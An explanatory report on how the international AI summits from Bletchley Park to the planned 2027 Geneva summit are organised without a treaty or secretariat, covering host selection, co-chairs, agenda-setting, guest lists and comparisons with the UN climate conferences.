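# How the international AI summits are run without a treaty or a secretariat

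## What are the AI summits, and what does it mean that they have no treaty or secretariat?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

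| Date | Place | Official name | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit 2023 | United Kingdom |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit 2026 | India |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Switzerland |

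The summit's name has changed every time, and its subject has tended to change too. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* announced a meeting on the risks of AI, especially at "the frontier", meaning the most capable systems of the day. By the Paris summit, "action" had replaced "safety" in the name. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, treats the new name as a sign of a real change, from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI. The Swiss chose a plainer name for 2027. Officials told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they wanted one in keeping with inclusivity and neutrality.

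These five meetings form a series because hosts and observers count them the same way; no founding document links them. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) already called that meeting "inaugural". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris as one series. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts New Delhi as the fourth summit and the first in the Global South. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, counts Geneva as the fifth.

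That count excludes many other meetings on AI. One of them, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is easy to mistake for part of the series because it meets in Geneva, the same city as the 2027 summit. It held its first session there in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

Even a summit's dates can be unclear. For New Delhi, NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives 16–21 February, while *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, from the same Indian government agency, gives 18–19 February. Both ranges make sense because a large public exhibition ran alongside the diplomacy. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* explains that the government kept the event open for an extra day, to 21 February, because so many people came. PMIndia's *PM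 to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* scheduled the prime minister to welcome foreign leaders on the 18th and formally open the summit on the 19th. With no secretariat, only the host can say which range is official.

### What an ordinary international body has

Governments that want a standing international body usually start by negotiating a treaty or some other founding agreement. The agreement sets up an organisation, and the organisation's staff then call the meetings. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, describes this as the classic order and gives the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) as an example. The UNFCCC's yearly conferences, the COPs (short for Conference of the Parties), move from country to country, as the AI summits do.

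A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. According to the UNFCCC's guide for the people who chair the climate talks (UNFCCC, 2025), governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, it came into force in 1994, and the first COP met in Berlin in March 1995. The conference took place almost three years after governments agreed the text.

A charter sets out what a body is for, which organs it has and what they may decide. Some organisations have a separate charter, but the climate convention covers these matters in its own articles. Article 7, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, creates the conference and names it the "supreme body" of the convention. It lists the conference's powers, which include reviewing what countries have done and setting up committees, and requires a session every year unless the conference decides otherwise. Under the more detailed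 rules in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), the presidency normally rotates among five regional groups of countries. The president, typically a minister from the host country, runs the sessions but "remains under the authority of the Conference".

The convention also has a membership list, with 198 members, or Parties, according to UNFCCC's *About the secretariat*. The list establishes which countries have a right to attend, so a host cannot leave out one it finds awkward. It also makes it possible to tell whether a decision counts, because two-thirds of the Parties must be present. A country that wants to leave must give formal notice. The United States did so on 27 February 2026, and under the treaty its withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then it is still a Party, whether or not it sends anyone.

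A secretariat is a permanent office with its own staff that serves a body regardless of who is hosting. Article 8 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* creates one for the climate talks. That secretariat has about 450 staff and has been in Bonn since 1996. It drafts the agenda for each session with the president's agreement and must send it to all Parties at least six weeks ahead. It also arranges interpreters, circulates documents and keeps records. Its staff are international civil servants who may not take instructions from any government, including the host's.

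The most recent climate conference, COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, offers two examples of how a treaty and a secretariat help. The first came a year before the conference, when Türkiye and Australia both insisted on hosting and their regional group could not choose between them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye to host COP31 climate summit after Australia concedes* reported fears that the conference would end up in Bonn, because the rules place it at the secretariat's seat when countries can't agree on a host. Australia eventually gave way, but under those rules COP31 would have taken place even if it hadn't.

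The second demonstration came at the close of the conference, which ended after nearly 48 hours of overtime "without an overarching deal", in the words of Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also reported that the talks had failed to agree on their planned "pact". But under Rule 16 of the rulebook, any item that a session leaves unfinished goes onto the next session's agenda automatically. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) lists three items that went forward this way: a work programme on cutting emissions, guidance on what national climate pledges should contain, and the way the talks take their own decisions. The next presidency inherits all three unless the whole conference decides to drop them.

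Even the climate rulebook is still officially a draft, because the Parties have never agreed on the rule about voting. Since 1995 they have applied every rule except that one. In practice they decide matters of substance by consensus, so the objections of some Parties were enough to block the Antalya text.

### What the AI summits have instead

The AI summits have none of the four. No state has ratified anything to take part. No charter sets the subject of the meetings or obliges anyone to hold another. There is no list of members either. The host invites whom it likes, so attendance can grow without any country formally joining. The UK invited 28 participants, counting the European Union as one, to the ministers' day at Bletchley Park, and the same 28 took part in the Seoul summit, which South Korea organised with the UK. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues noted that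 France was expecting more than 90 countries.

Each host uses its own officials in place of a secretariat. For the 2027 summit, Switzerland's ministry for the environment, transport, energy and communications did the groundwork with help from the foreign ministry and in close contact with India, the previous host, and the Swiss budget covers the costs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government later appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. All of these people work for Switzerland and will presumably move on to other work when the summit is over. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), an update of the Oxford memo, calls this arrangement an "ad hoc secretariat". The phrase is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean a permanent office.

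The 2025 memo calls the series a "reverse" case because the meetings came first and any institution would have to develop from them. One advantage is speed. Because there was nothing to ratify, the second summit could open less than seven months after the first.

Four terms from summit diplomacy come up constantly in what follows.

- A **sherpa** is the personal representative of a head of state or government, who prepares a summit and does most of the bargaining before the leaders arrive.
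- A **communiqué** is the statement that participants issue at the end of a meeting to record what they agree on; the AI summits usually call theirs a declaration.
- A **deliverable** is anything a summit produces or commissions, such as the declaration that countries agreed at Bletchley Park or the international scientific report on AI safety that grew out of the early summits.
- **Intersessional work** is whatever happens between one meeting and the next.

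The missing secretariat is easiest to notice in the last of these. Climate negotiators meet in the middle of each year, usually in Bonn, and an elected committee of 11 officials called the Bureau handles matters that come up between sessions. For the AI summits, someone has to volunteer to do this work. Switzerland has arranged a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI offered in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track what participants had promised at the summits so far. No government or summit text assigns it this task, and it could stop at any time.

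### The design problem

Velasco and colleagues want the summit series to have more structure, but their 2025 memo, which drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, also explains why the current looseness may be useful.

The argument is roughly as follows. A government that can choose a summit's theme, guests and form can fit the event to its own interests, industry and politics, which gives its leader a reason to put time, money and reputation into it. A prominent leader's backing gives the summit prestige. The sherpas can use that prestige, and a fixed public date, to get commitments that governments and companies might otherwise have delayed. If the host loses its freedom to shape the summit, the leader may lose interest and hand the event to a junior minister.

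But the next host has the same freedom, so it can choose a different theme and guest list and drop the previous summit's business. At Seoul, for example, AI companies promised to present their plans for managing risk at the Paris summit. No equivalent of rule 16 put the item on the French agenda, and there were no permanent staff to remind anyone of it, so France had to choose to include it.

Climate hosts have some freedom too. In Antalya, the Turkish presidency launched its own initiatives on clean energy and zero waste alongside the negotiations, but it could not cancel or redefine the negotiations themselves. An AI summit has no comparable negotiations outside the host's control. Anything meant to last from one summit to the next, such as a subject, a promise or a report, therefore lasts only if the next host is willing to continue it.

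Velasco and colleagues credit the flexible format with securing high-level attention, but they add that the reason may instead be the determined efforts of particular leaders, especially in Britain and France. How severe the trade-off is depends on which explanation is right, and a handful of summits can hardly settle that. Governments could add many rules without losing this attention if the leaders' efforts explain it, but if the flexibility does, each new rule makes hosting a little less attractive to the people whose attention the series depends on.

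## How are the host and co-chair of each summit chosen?

No document sets out how a government becomes host of an AI summit. In practice, a government has volunteered, the current host has accepted the offer, and the choice has been announced at the current host's summit. There has been no public vote or open contest between candidates.

| Summit | Announcement of the host | Opening day | Notice |
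|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 7 June 2023, by Britain itself | 1 November 2023 | just under 5 months |
| Seoul | 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park | 21 May 2024 | 6½ months |
| Paris | 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park | 10 February 2025 | 15 months |
| New Delhi | 11 February 2025, at Paris | 16 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Geneva | 19 February 2026, at New Delhi | 21 June 2027 (planned) | 16 months |

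### The first four hosts

Britain appointed itself host of the first global summit on AI safety. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced during a visit to Washington in June 2023 that Britain would hold the summit later that year. There was no earlier host to consult, but President Biden welcomed the plan the next day. The British government announced the location and dates only in late August, about ten weeks before the opening.

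On the first day at Bletchley Park, Britain named the next two hosts. South Korea had agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would hold the next in-person summit in a year's time. The British announcement gave no reasons for these choices. The word "agreed" suggests that Britain asked South Korea, though France may well have volunteered.

Both summits opened later than planned, Seoul by three weeks and Paris by three months. Seoul also grew beyond a virtual meeting, with leaders meeting online and ministers in person, according to *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of planning slides from early 2026 by Japan's Cabinet Office. Britain and South Korea confirmed the Seoul dates only in April 2024, weeks before the summit.

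India became host in a different way. President Macron invited Prime Minister Modi to co-chair the Paris summit, and Modi said in his closing remarks there, on 11 February 2025, that India would be happy to host the next one. The declaration that countries endorsed in Paris mentioned several upcoming AI meetings, including one in Kigali, but not India's summit. Still, nobody seems to have objected to India hosting, and within months other governments were treating the matter as settled.

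### How Switzerland became the host for 2027

Switzerland's bid is much better documented than the others. It also began in Paris. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department covers communications, had attended the Bletchley Park summit, and in Paris he said Switzerland was interested in hosting a future one, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).

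On 25 June 2025, almost eight months before the New Delhi summit, Switzerland's Federal Council stated its intention to hold a summit in Geneva in 2027. The Council, the country's seven-member cabinet, told two ministries to start preparing in collaboration with India and to produce a detailed budget by early 2026.

On 28 January 2026, the Swiss Federal Council confirmed that it intended to host a summit. It reported that the preparatory work was complete and the funding secured, but it left the "final decision" to the New Delhi summit the following month and did not say who would make it.

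Three weeks later Guy Parmelin, who holds Switzerland's one-year rotating presidency, made the announcement in New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Council's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) reports that he made it "during the summit" but, again, does not say which body made the decision.

The assembled leaders may have made the decision, but Swissinfo reported no vote or debate on it. According to its article *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parmelin told a working session of heads of state and ministers, with Modi and Brazil's President Lula present, that Switzerland "is ready to host the next summit in Geneva". He introduced this as an announcement, though the quoted words alone could be read as an offer awaiting acceptance.

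India is the likelier candidate. Swiss officials had been working with their Indian counterparts since the previous summer, and Parmelin met Modi on the day of the announcement. ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports that Maya Tissafi, the Swiss ambassador to India, later described a handover from Modi to Parmelin. But the evidence is thin. The Swiss account of the leaders' conversation is about trade, and the Indian summary, on narendramodi.in, covers the relationship between the two countries and a trade agreement. Neither mentions the two men deciding who would host.

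The headline of the Swiss Federal Council's February press release said that Parmelin "announces" the Geneva summit. In August, the Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) listed that release under a different title, in which he "secures Geneva as venue". The word "secures" also suggests that somebody else could have withheld the summit from Geneva.

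Most likely, Switzerland made the decision, India agreed privately well before February, and the leaders at the summit were told of it but not asked to approve it. Other governments had already concluded this. In slides prepared before the New Delhi summit, Japan's Cabinet Office noted that Switzerland had declared it would host in 2027, and it looked for openings from 2028 onwards. Leaving a "final decision" to New Delhi may have been mostly a courtesy that let India hold the handover at its own event.

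The host city of the 2027 summit was known before the dates were. On 6 May 2026, officials from the Swiss communications office (BAKOM) told an online workshop that they were aiming for the second quarter of 2027 but had not fixed a day, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). BAKOM had published the dates by 14 August. Anyone planning to attend therefore had sixteen months' notice of the city and at least ten months' notice of the dates.

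That is far better than Seoul, but it doesn't resolve the complaint in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) that there is no transparent process for choosing future hosts. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, who work for groups that try to give civil society a voice at the summits, argue that civil society organisations can't prepare over several years and end up in "a cycle of reactive engagement". Swiss press releases gave enough notice to start preparing for Geneva in June 2025, but an organisation in Nairobi or Lima would have had to know to check them.

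### Who will host in 2028?

The United Arab Emirates is the expected host, though the record is muddled.

Parmelin was the first to say publicly that the Emirates would host the 2028 summit, on the day he announced Geneva for 2027. Swissinfo reported that he looked forward to working with the Emirates, "which will host the summit in 2028". BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports similar remarks to journalists at the Swiss pavilion. Both outlets were paraphrasing, so the remark about 2028 could be a journalist's addition. Dubai Eye's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* (2026) is more definite and credits the announcement to Parmelin. The Swiss Federal Council's written release that day does not include the announcement, and mentions the Emirates only because Parmelin had met the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi.

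Two days later, the Emirates' state news agency reported that the country would host the 2028 summit and also co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva (published by Sharjah 24 as *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2026). Hickok and colleagues wrote in March that neither claim had been confirmed. That may be too strict for the 2028 claim, given the remarks several outlets attributed to Parmelin in February.

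But in May the Swiss sounded less sure. According to the Global Network Initiative, their communications office told participants at the online workshop that the Emirates and Japan had both "expressed interest in hosting future summits in the series". A country that already has the 2028 summit would not normally be described that way. The officials may have been speaking loosely, or avoiding a promise about something that only a later summit could settle.

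On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her government to work towards holding an AI summit in Japan as early as possible, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. Soon afterwards, Japan's Cabinet Office drew up slides with a plan to host in 2028 or later. Since there is nowhere to apply to host a summit, Japanese officials would use the New Delhi summit to find out which other countries wanted to host, then start detailed planning based on what they heard. The Cabinet Office noted on the same slide that other countries were reportedly considering hosting too.

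Japan presumably learned in New Delhi that the Emirates had the 2028 summit, but it did not drop the idea of hosting one. On 10 July 2026 Takaichi told the responsible minister to coordinate promptly with "the countries concerned" on an early summit in Japan (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). Four days later the cabinet adopted a plan in which it promised a summit "at an early opportunity" (Japan's Cabinet Office, *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan*, 2026). A Japanese vice-minister also told the United Nations' Global Dialogue that month that Japan wished to host soon (Onishi, *ＡＩガバナンスに関するグローバル・ダイアログ 大西政務官ステートメント*).

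None of these three statements gives a year. The government may have changed its target to 2029 without announcing it, or it may still hope that 2028 will become available.

By December 2026, the Emirates had publicly claimed the 2028 summit, the Swiss president had reportedly endorsed the claim, and no rival had declared for that year. The Federal Council had not confirmed the Emirates as host in its main releases on the summit. If the usual pattern holds, the formal announcement will come in Geneva in June 2027. There is a precedent for naming a host two summits ahead, as Britain did so for France.

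### The working rule, and how others do it

There is good evidence for the first and last steps of the pattern, in which a country volunteers and the choice is announced at the summit. The middle step, the sitting host's agreement, is an inference from Britain's naming of its successors and from the months that Swiss officials spent working with India. No sitting host is known to have turned a volunteer down, so it is hard to say whether the host can block a volunteer or agrees only as a courtesy.

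Because governments volunteer to host, the hosts tend to be those that want something from the job. Japan's Cabinet Office argued in its slides that chairing a summit would raise Japan's standing at a time of rivalry between the United States and China, and would spread the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that Japan launched through the G7 in 2023. It also listed foreign companies, talent and investment among the expected benefits. The Swiss Federal Council likewise expected a summit to strengthen Switzerland's position as a research hub. These ambitions also give a government reason to do the job well.

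The presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, passes from one member to the next each year in a fixed order, and the member holding it hosts the summit. France held it in 2026, and everyone knew long before then that the United States would follow in 2027. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, which shows that an informal group can still have a predictable rule. But its membership is settled, while the AI summits would have to decide who belongs before anyone could draw up a rota, and that may be harder to negotiate than the rota itself.

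At the UN climate conferences, the region whose turn it is agrees on a candidate, and the conference then formally accepts the offer. When Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host COP31, the conference would have gone to Bonn by default if they had not settled their dispute. The AI summits have no such fallback. If Japan and the United Arab Emirates both insisted on hosting in 2028, no body would have the authority to choose between them, and if no country volunteered, there would be no summit.

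### What does a co-chair do?

A co-chair or co-host is a second government that shares the chairing or organising of a summit. The title has gone to a different kind of partner each time, and the amount of work involved has varied widely.

Britain's role at Seoul was the most substantial. Participants could reasonably have seen the summit as a continuation of the previous one, which Britain had run at Bletchley Park. Britain and South Korea organised Seoul together. Sunak and President Yoon co-chaired the leaders' session, ministers from both countries chaired the next day's meeting, and the two governments jointly announced the safety commitments that AI companies made there.

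France organised the Paris summit, and Macron invited India, which would host the next one, to be co-chair. The title gave Modi a place beside Macron at the opening and a natural moment to offer New Delhi as the next venue. It is harder to establish whether it also gave Indian officials much say over the summit's text. India might have become the next host without being co-chair, since it wanted to host and had no visible competitor for 2026.

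New Delhi seems to have had no co-chair. Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office listed Seoul as a joint British and South Korean summit and Paris as French with an Indian co-chair, but listed only India for New Delhi. The slides predate the event, so a co-chair could have been added later, but Switzerland also credited only India in its statements during and after the summit. Switzerland had prepared alongside India for months, as one might expect of an incoming co-chair, but it had no title, so a handover evidently doesn't require one.

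Sources differ on the Emirates' role in the Geneva summit. Sharjah 24 reported a claim that the country will "co-chair". Al Jundi (2026), an Emirati military magazine, described the summit as "co-hosted" by Switzerland and the Emirates. Dubai Eye made the weaker claim that Switzerland was interested in a partnership, which is close to BOOM's report of Parmelin's own remarks.

Swiss officials have not used either of the grander terms in their main statements. The day after Parmelin's announcement, Thomas Schneider, a senior official at the communications office, told the New Delhi summit that Switzerland would be the host and hoped to collaborate "with all countries and all stakeholders" (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). When the Swiss Federal Council described in August how it would organise the summit, it mentioned only Swiss ministries and its own delegate. *Switzerland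 to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* names another supposed co-host, the UN's telecommunications agency. This looks like a mix-up with AI for Good, the agency's annual conference, where Rösti was speaking that day.

The question was still open in October, when Parmelin visited New Delhi. He said there that Switzerland was "exploring how cooperation with key partners could be structured", according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). He named one key partner, India.

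Türkiye and Australia faced a similar problem over COP31 and settled it by agreeing that Türkiye would host the conference and Australia would lead the negotiations, so each country knew its role. No text defines what a co-chair of an AI summit is, so the United Arab Emirates can announce that it is one while Switzerland still calls it a partner.

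## What does the host decide?

The host of an AI summit decides most of the matters that a charter would settle in an ordinary international body. It chooses the name, the themes, the people who prepare the agenda, the guests, and who may enter which room. Other governments can complain about these choices or decline to attend, but they have no vote on them.

### The name and the themes

Choosing the summit's name is the simplest of these powers. On 23 June 2026 Katharina Frey, an adviser on AI at the Swiss foreign ministry, said "we have decided" that the 2027 meeting would be the Geneva AI Summit, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). In February some news outlets had assumed that India's name would carry over and written of an "AI Impact Summit" in Geneva and another in the Emirates. Switzerland dropped "Impact", and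 no rule required it to ask anyone first.

The name a host chooses can commit it to a subject. "Safety" in the name of the Bletchley Park summit made the topic clear to guests, whereas "Action" and "Impact" could cover almost anything. South Korea and Switzerland named their summits after the host city, which left the subject entirely open.

The themes matter more, and they have widened. Velasco's post *The AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit, describes the themes of the first three summits. Bletchley Park dealt only with the safety of advanced (or "frontier") AI. Seoul kept that subject and added innovation and inclusivity. France then divided the preparation for its summit into five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was one part of the trust workstream.

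A host can shrink a topic without removing it from the agenda, as France did with safety at the Paris summit. Safety went from being the whole agenda to being part of one of five strands. Because it was still on the programme, governments that cared about it had little to protest about.

India grouped its summit around people, planet and progress, and set up seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI. Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. BAKOM describes this framework as open enough to take in new developments. It also gives the organisers a lot of discretion, because almost any proposal fits one of the two priorities and they can accept or refuse it without contradicting their theme.

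### Who can put an item on the agenda, and who can strike one off?

A few people controlled Britain's preparation for the summit. Sunak appointed two personal representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the former G7 sherpa Jonathan Black, and the government published five objectives about two months before the summit. An academic, a company or a foreign government that wanted a topic discussed had to persuade this team or the prime minister's office, and the same people could later drop the topic.

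France set up a much larger organising structure than Britain had. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site a month before the Paris summit, describes a steering committee with members from governments, civil society, universities and industry, consultations with citizens and experts, and webinars to keep civil society groups up to date. Working groups prepared particular subjects. A researcher in one of these groups had a recognised way to propose an item, which the British arrangements had not offered.

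In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues explain that a host typically works with technical experts and others on a detailed agenda but makes the final decision, so a proposed item could still be dropped. Hickok and colleagues judge that the Paris committee and working groups had "variable impact". They campaign for civil society and so have a stake in the matter, but their judgment is consistent with the French set-up, which gave the committee no veto.

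India added a third route. It had expert engagement groups as well as working groups, and it accredited events that outside organisations ran before and around the summit. Hickok and colleagues held one of these events, with more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Accreditation let organisers put almost any subject on the wider programme, and some civil society sessions were part of the main programme. By their account, though, these discussions had little influence on the official decisions. The terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", they write, so a host government can also refuse an organisation a place.

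The Swiss preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit are the easiest to follow because much of the early work is documented. On 1 April 2026, at the Swiss government's invitation, the ICT4Peace Foundation hosted a workshop on what the summit should aim to achieve, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. Two Swiss ambassadors helped to run it: Thomas Schneider of the communications office and Markus Reubi, who leads the project at the foreign ministry.

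The organisers published the results as GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). The 42 people at the roundtable came by invitation, most of them from Swiss institutions. Anyone else could write in through an online form, and 55 did. The two groups wanted five subjects on the agenda:

- trusted infrastructure, including open AI models;
- practical tools for governing AI;
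- AI literacy and adoption;
- human rights and humanitarian law;
- help for smaller states and developing countries.

Four months later the Federal Council chose its two priorities, which were much broader. All five subjects could fit within them, but the Council did not commit to any of the five.

In June 2025 the Swiss government expected the summit to highlight international law and fundamental rights, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, and Swiss officials told ThePrint the same a year later. Neither phrase appears in the theme or the two priorities that the Swiss Federal Council announced in August 2026. The organisers may well bring both back under "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". If they don't, the Swiss government will have left them out without needing agreement from anyone else.

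The Council made Fabiola Gianotti, its Delegate for the summit, responsible for carrying out its plan. She coordinates the preparations, helps shape the summit's position and practical focus, recruits high-level participants and suggests possible initiatives and outcomes. She can therefore propose an item with some authority, but the Council sets her objectives. Albert Rösti's ministry leads the work inside the administration.

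Outside organisations can also run "Road to Geneva" events on subjects they choose, if the government approves the event. ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that a Lausanne gathering on digital trust received the label. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists another labelled event, a November conference on how countries can avoid depending on American and Chinese AI. The label puts a topic in front of Swiss officials and other likely participants, but does not guarantee it any time in Geneva.

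Switzerland's umbrella association for digitalisation, digitalswitzerland, has a more direct way to influence the summit. It is coordinating a national AI Action Plan that it expects to be the central Swiss contribution. Rösti encouraged the plan at the association's forum in November 2025. By contrast, the Federal Council promised in August that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

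| Summit | Who prepared the agenda | Who could propose an item | Who could strike one off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | A small official team | Anyone who could persuade that team | The British government |
| Paris | French officials, with a steering committee and working groups | Committee and group members; citizens and experts through a consultation | The French government |
| New Delhi | Indian officials, with working groups and expert engagement groups | Group members; organisers of accredited events, for the wider programme | The Indian government |
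| Geneva | A lead ministry and the Delegate | The Delegate; people who answer consultations or run approved events; the Swiss parliament | The Federal Council |

The third column has grown since 2023, but the fourth has hardly changed. The Seoul summit is a partial exception because Britain and South Korea organised it together, so each could presumably have blocked the other's ideas.

### The guest list

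Britain's most disputed choice in 2023 was to invite China. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI required at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Some in his own party disagreed, including his predecessor Liz Truss, who urged him to withdraw the invitation.

Rishi Sunak kept China's invitation but limited it to the first day, when China joined the ministers' meeting and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China met at leaders' level and agreed a further statement on testing AI systems for safety. Because no membership list gave any government a right to attend both days, Britain could include a rival in the general discussion and leave it out of the more sensitive one.

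Britain's reasons for the rest of the list are harder to work out. Velasco and colleagues name all 28 participants, which included all the G7 countries, several large emerging economies, three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and some smaller states with an interest in technology, such as Israel and Singapore. Britain left out four members of the G20, the group of large economies: Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina. Russia's absence is easy to understand, since it was at war with Ukraine, which was on the list. The reasons for leaving out the other three are less clear, and a host doesn't have to give any.

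The invitation list for Bletchley Park may have influenced who hosts later summits. South Korea, France, India and Switzerland were all on it, as were the United Arab Emirates and Japan, the two governments known to want a later summit. These countries were already interested in AI, so they may have wanted to host anyway. Still, governments that attended were better placed to offer than those that did not.

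The Seoul summit kept the same guest list. France then invited far more countries, and India also opened its summit to the general public. Inviting more countries takes some control away from the host, because leaving one out is more conspicuous when almost every other country is coming, but it also means the host doesn't have to defend a short list.

The host also decides which companies to invite. Velasco and colleagues treat this as the easier choice, because only a handful of firms build the most advanced systems. The host must still decide which other firms to include, and whether a company speaks to ministers or only appears on a panel.

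### The first draft

Hosts have published little about how they write their declarations. In normal diplomatic practice, the host circulates a draft and the other governments' sherpas send back changes. Writing the draft gives the host an advantage, because a topic stays in unless somebody objects, and somebody has to propose any topic the host left out. Few sherpas want to fight over every paragraph of a non-binding document.

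Much of the negotiation over wording seems to happen before a summit opens. Britain published the Bletchley Park declaration on the first day of the summit, so governments must have settled all or nearly all of the text before their ministers met. A country that wanted to change it had to do so in the preceding weeks, through whatever channel the British offered.

An invitation does not guarantee a say in the drafting. Velasco and colleagues distinguish between countries that only observe, those that contribute to discussions, and those that directly negotiate the final agreement. The host could plausibly have negotiated with every participant when there were 28, but with 90 or more it has a strong reason to work through the difficult passages with a few governments first and then show the result to the rest. The hosts have not said whether they did this.

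Swiss officials began gathering material for a text more than a year before the summit. At the workshop in April 2026, Schneider asked people which political outcomes they needed or wanted. He also asked them to consider potential allies and opponents, and how likely each outcome was to win support. An idea that seems certain to fail can therefore be dropped before there is a draft.

The host cannot make anyone endorse the final text. A government that dislikes it can refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, and the prospect of a public refusal gives that government some influence over the wording.

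### Who gets into the room

As the guest lists grew, hosts increasingly also limited which guests could enter the main sessions. *The AI Action Summit and beyond* forecast that civil society would make up a third of the participants in Paris, but Hickok and colleagues describe access to the main summit there as restricted. Both accounts can be true, because someone could take part in the wider event without entering the leaders' session.

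The same division was sharper in New Delhi. Members of the public could attend the summit, but the organisers did not admit civil society on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Security may explain some of this, but it doesn't explain why company executives could be there and civil society could not.

Hickok and colleagues want future hosts to have officials, companies and civil society deliberate in the same sessions. Switzerland will decide whether that happens in Geneva. The Federal Council's August announcement listed governments, international organisations, academics, businesses and civil society as participants but did not say who may enter which session. At the April roundtable, several people had asked for openness about access, including who is invited and how the organisers choose.

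The host also controls who can enter the country. Some of the people who wrote to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace proposed fast-track visas, and payments for participants from lower-income countries. Without such help, an activist from a poor country could be invited to Geneva and still be unable to get there.

### What limits the host?

Promises from earlier summits are the weakest limit on the host. France could have left the risk plans that companies promised at Seoul off the Paris agenda, though this would have hurt its reputation somewhat and probably irritated the British and South Korean governments. Hickok and colleagues point out that no framework tracks such commitments from one summit to the next, so a host that drops one may face few questions.

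The need for powerful guests constrains the host much more. A summit on AI without the United States or China would look like a failure, and so would one without the leading companies. Some participants at the Swiss roundtable noted that progress on military uses of AI depends on whether the major powers will engage at all, whereas on other issues a coalition of willing countries could go ahead without them. A host that wants a visible success has a reason to prefer those other issues. The major powers can therefore keep a subject off the agenda without asking, if the host expects them to stay away or refuse to sign because of it.

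The summits also compete for the time of heads of government and company chiefs with other events, which Velasco lists as including the G7 and G20 summits, the World Economic Forum and the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good conference. She argues that top people will skip a summit that offers nothing distinctive. The host can't order them to attend, so it has to offer something they want, such as a prominent speech, a meeting with the head of government or an announcement of their own. Hickok and colleagues complain that the lasting image of the New Delhi summit was of Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives. The executives' presence helped India show that its summit mattered, which gave them bargaining power.

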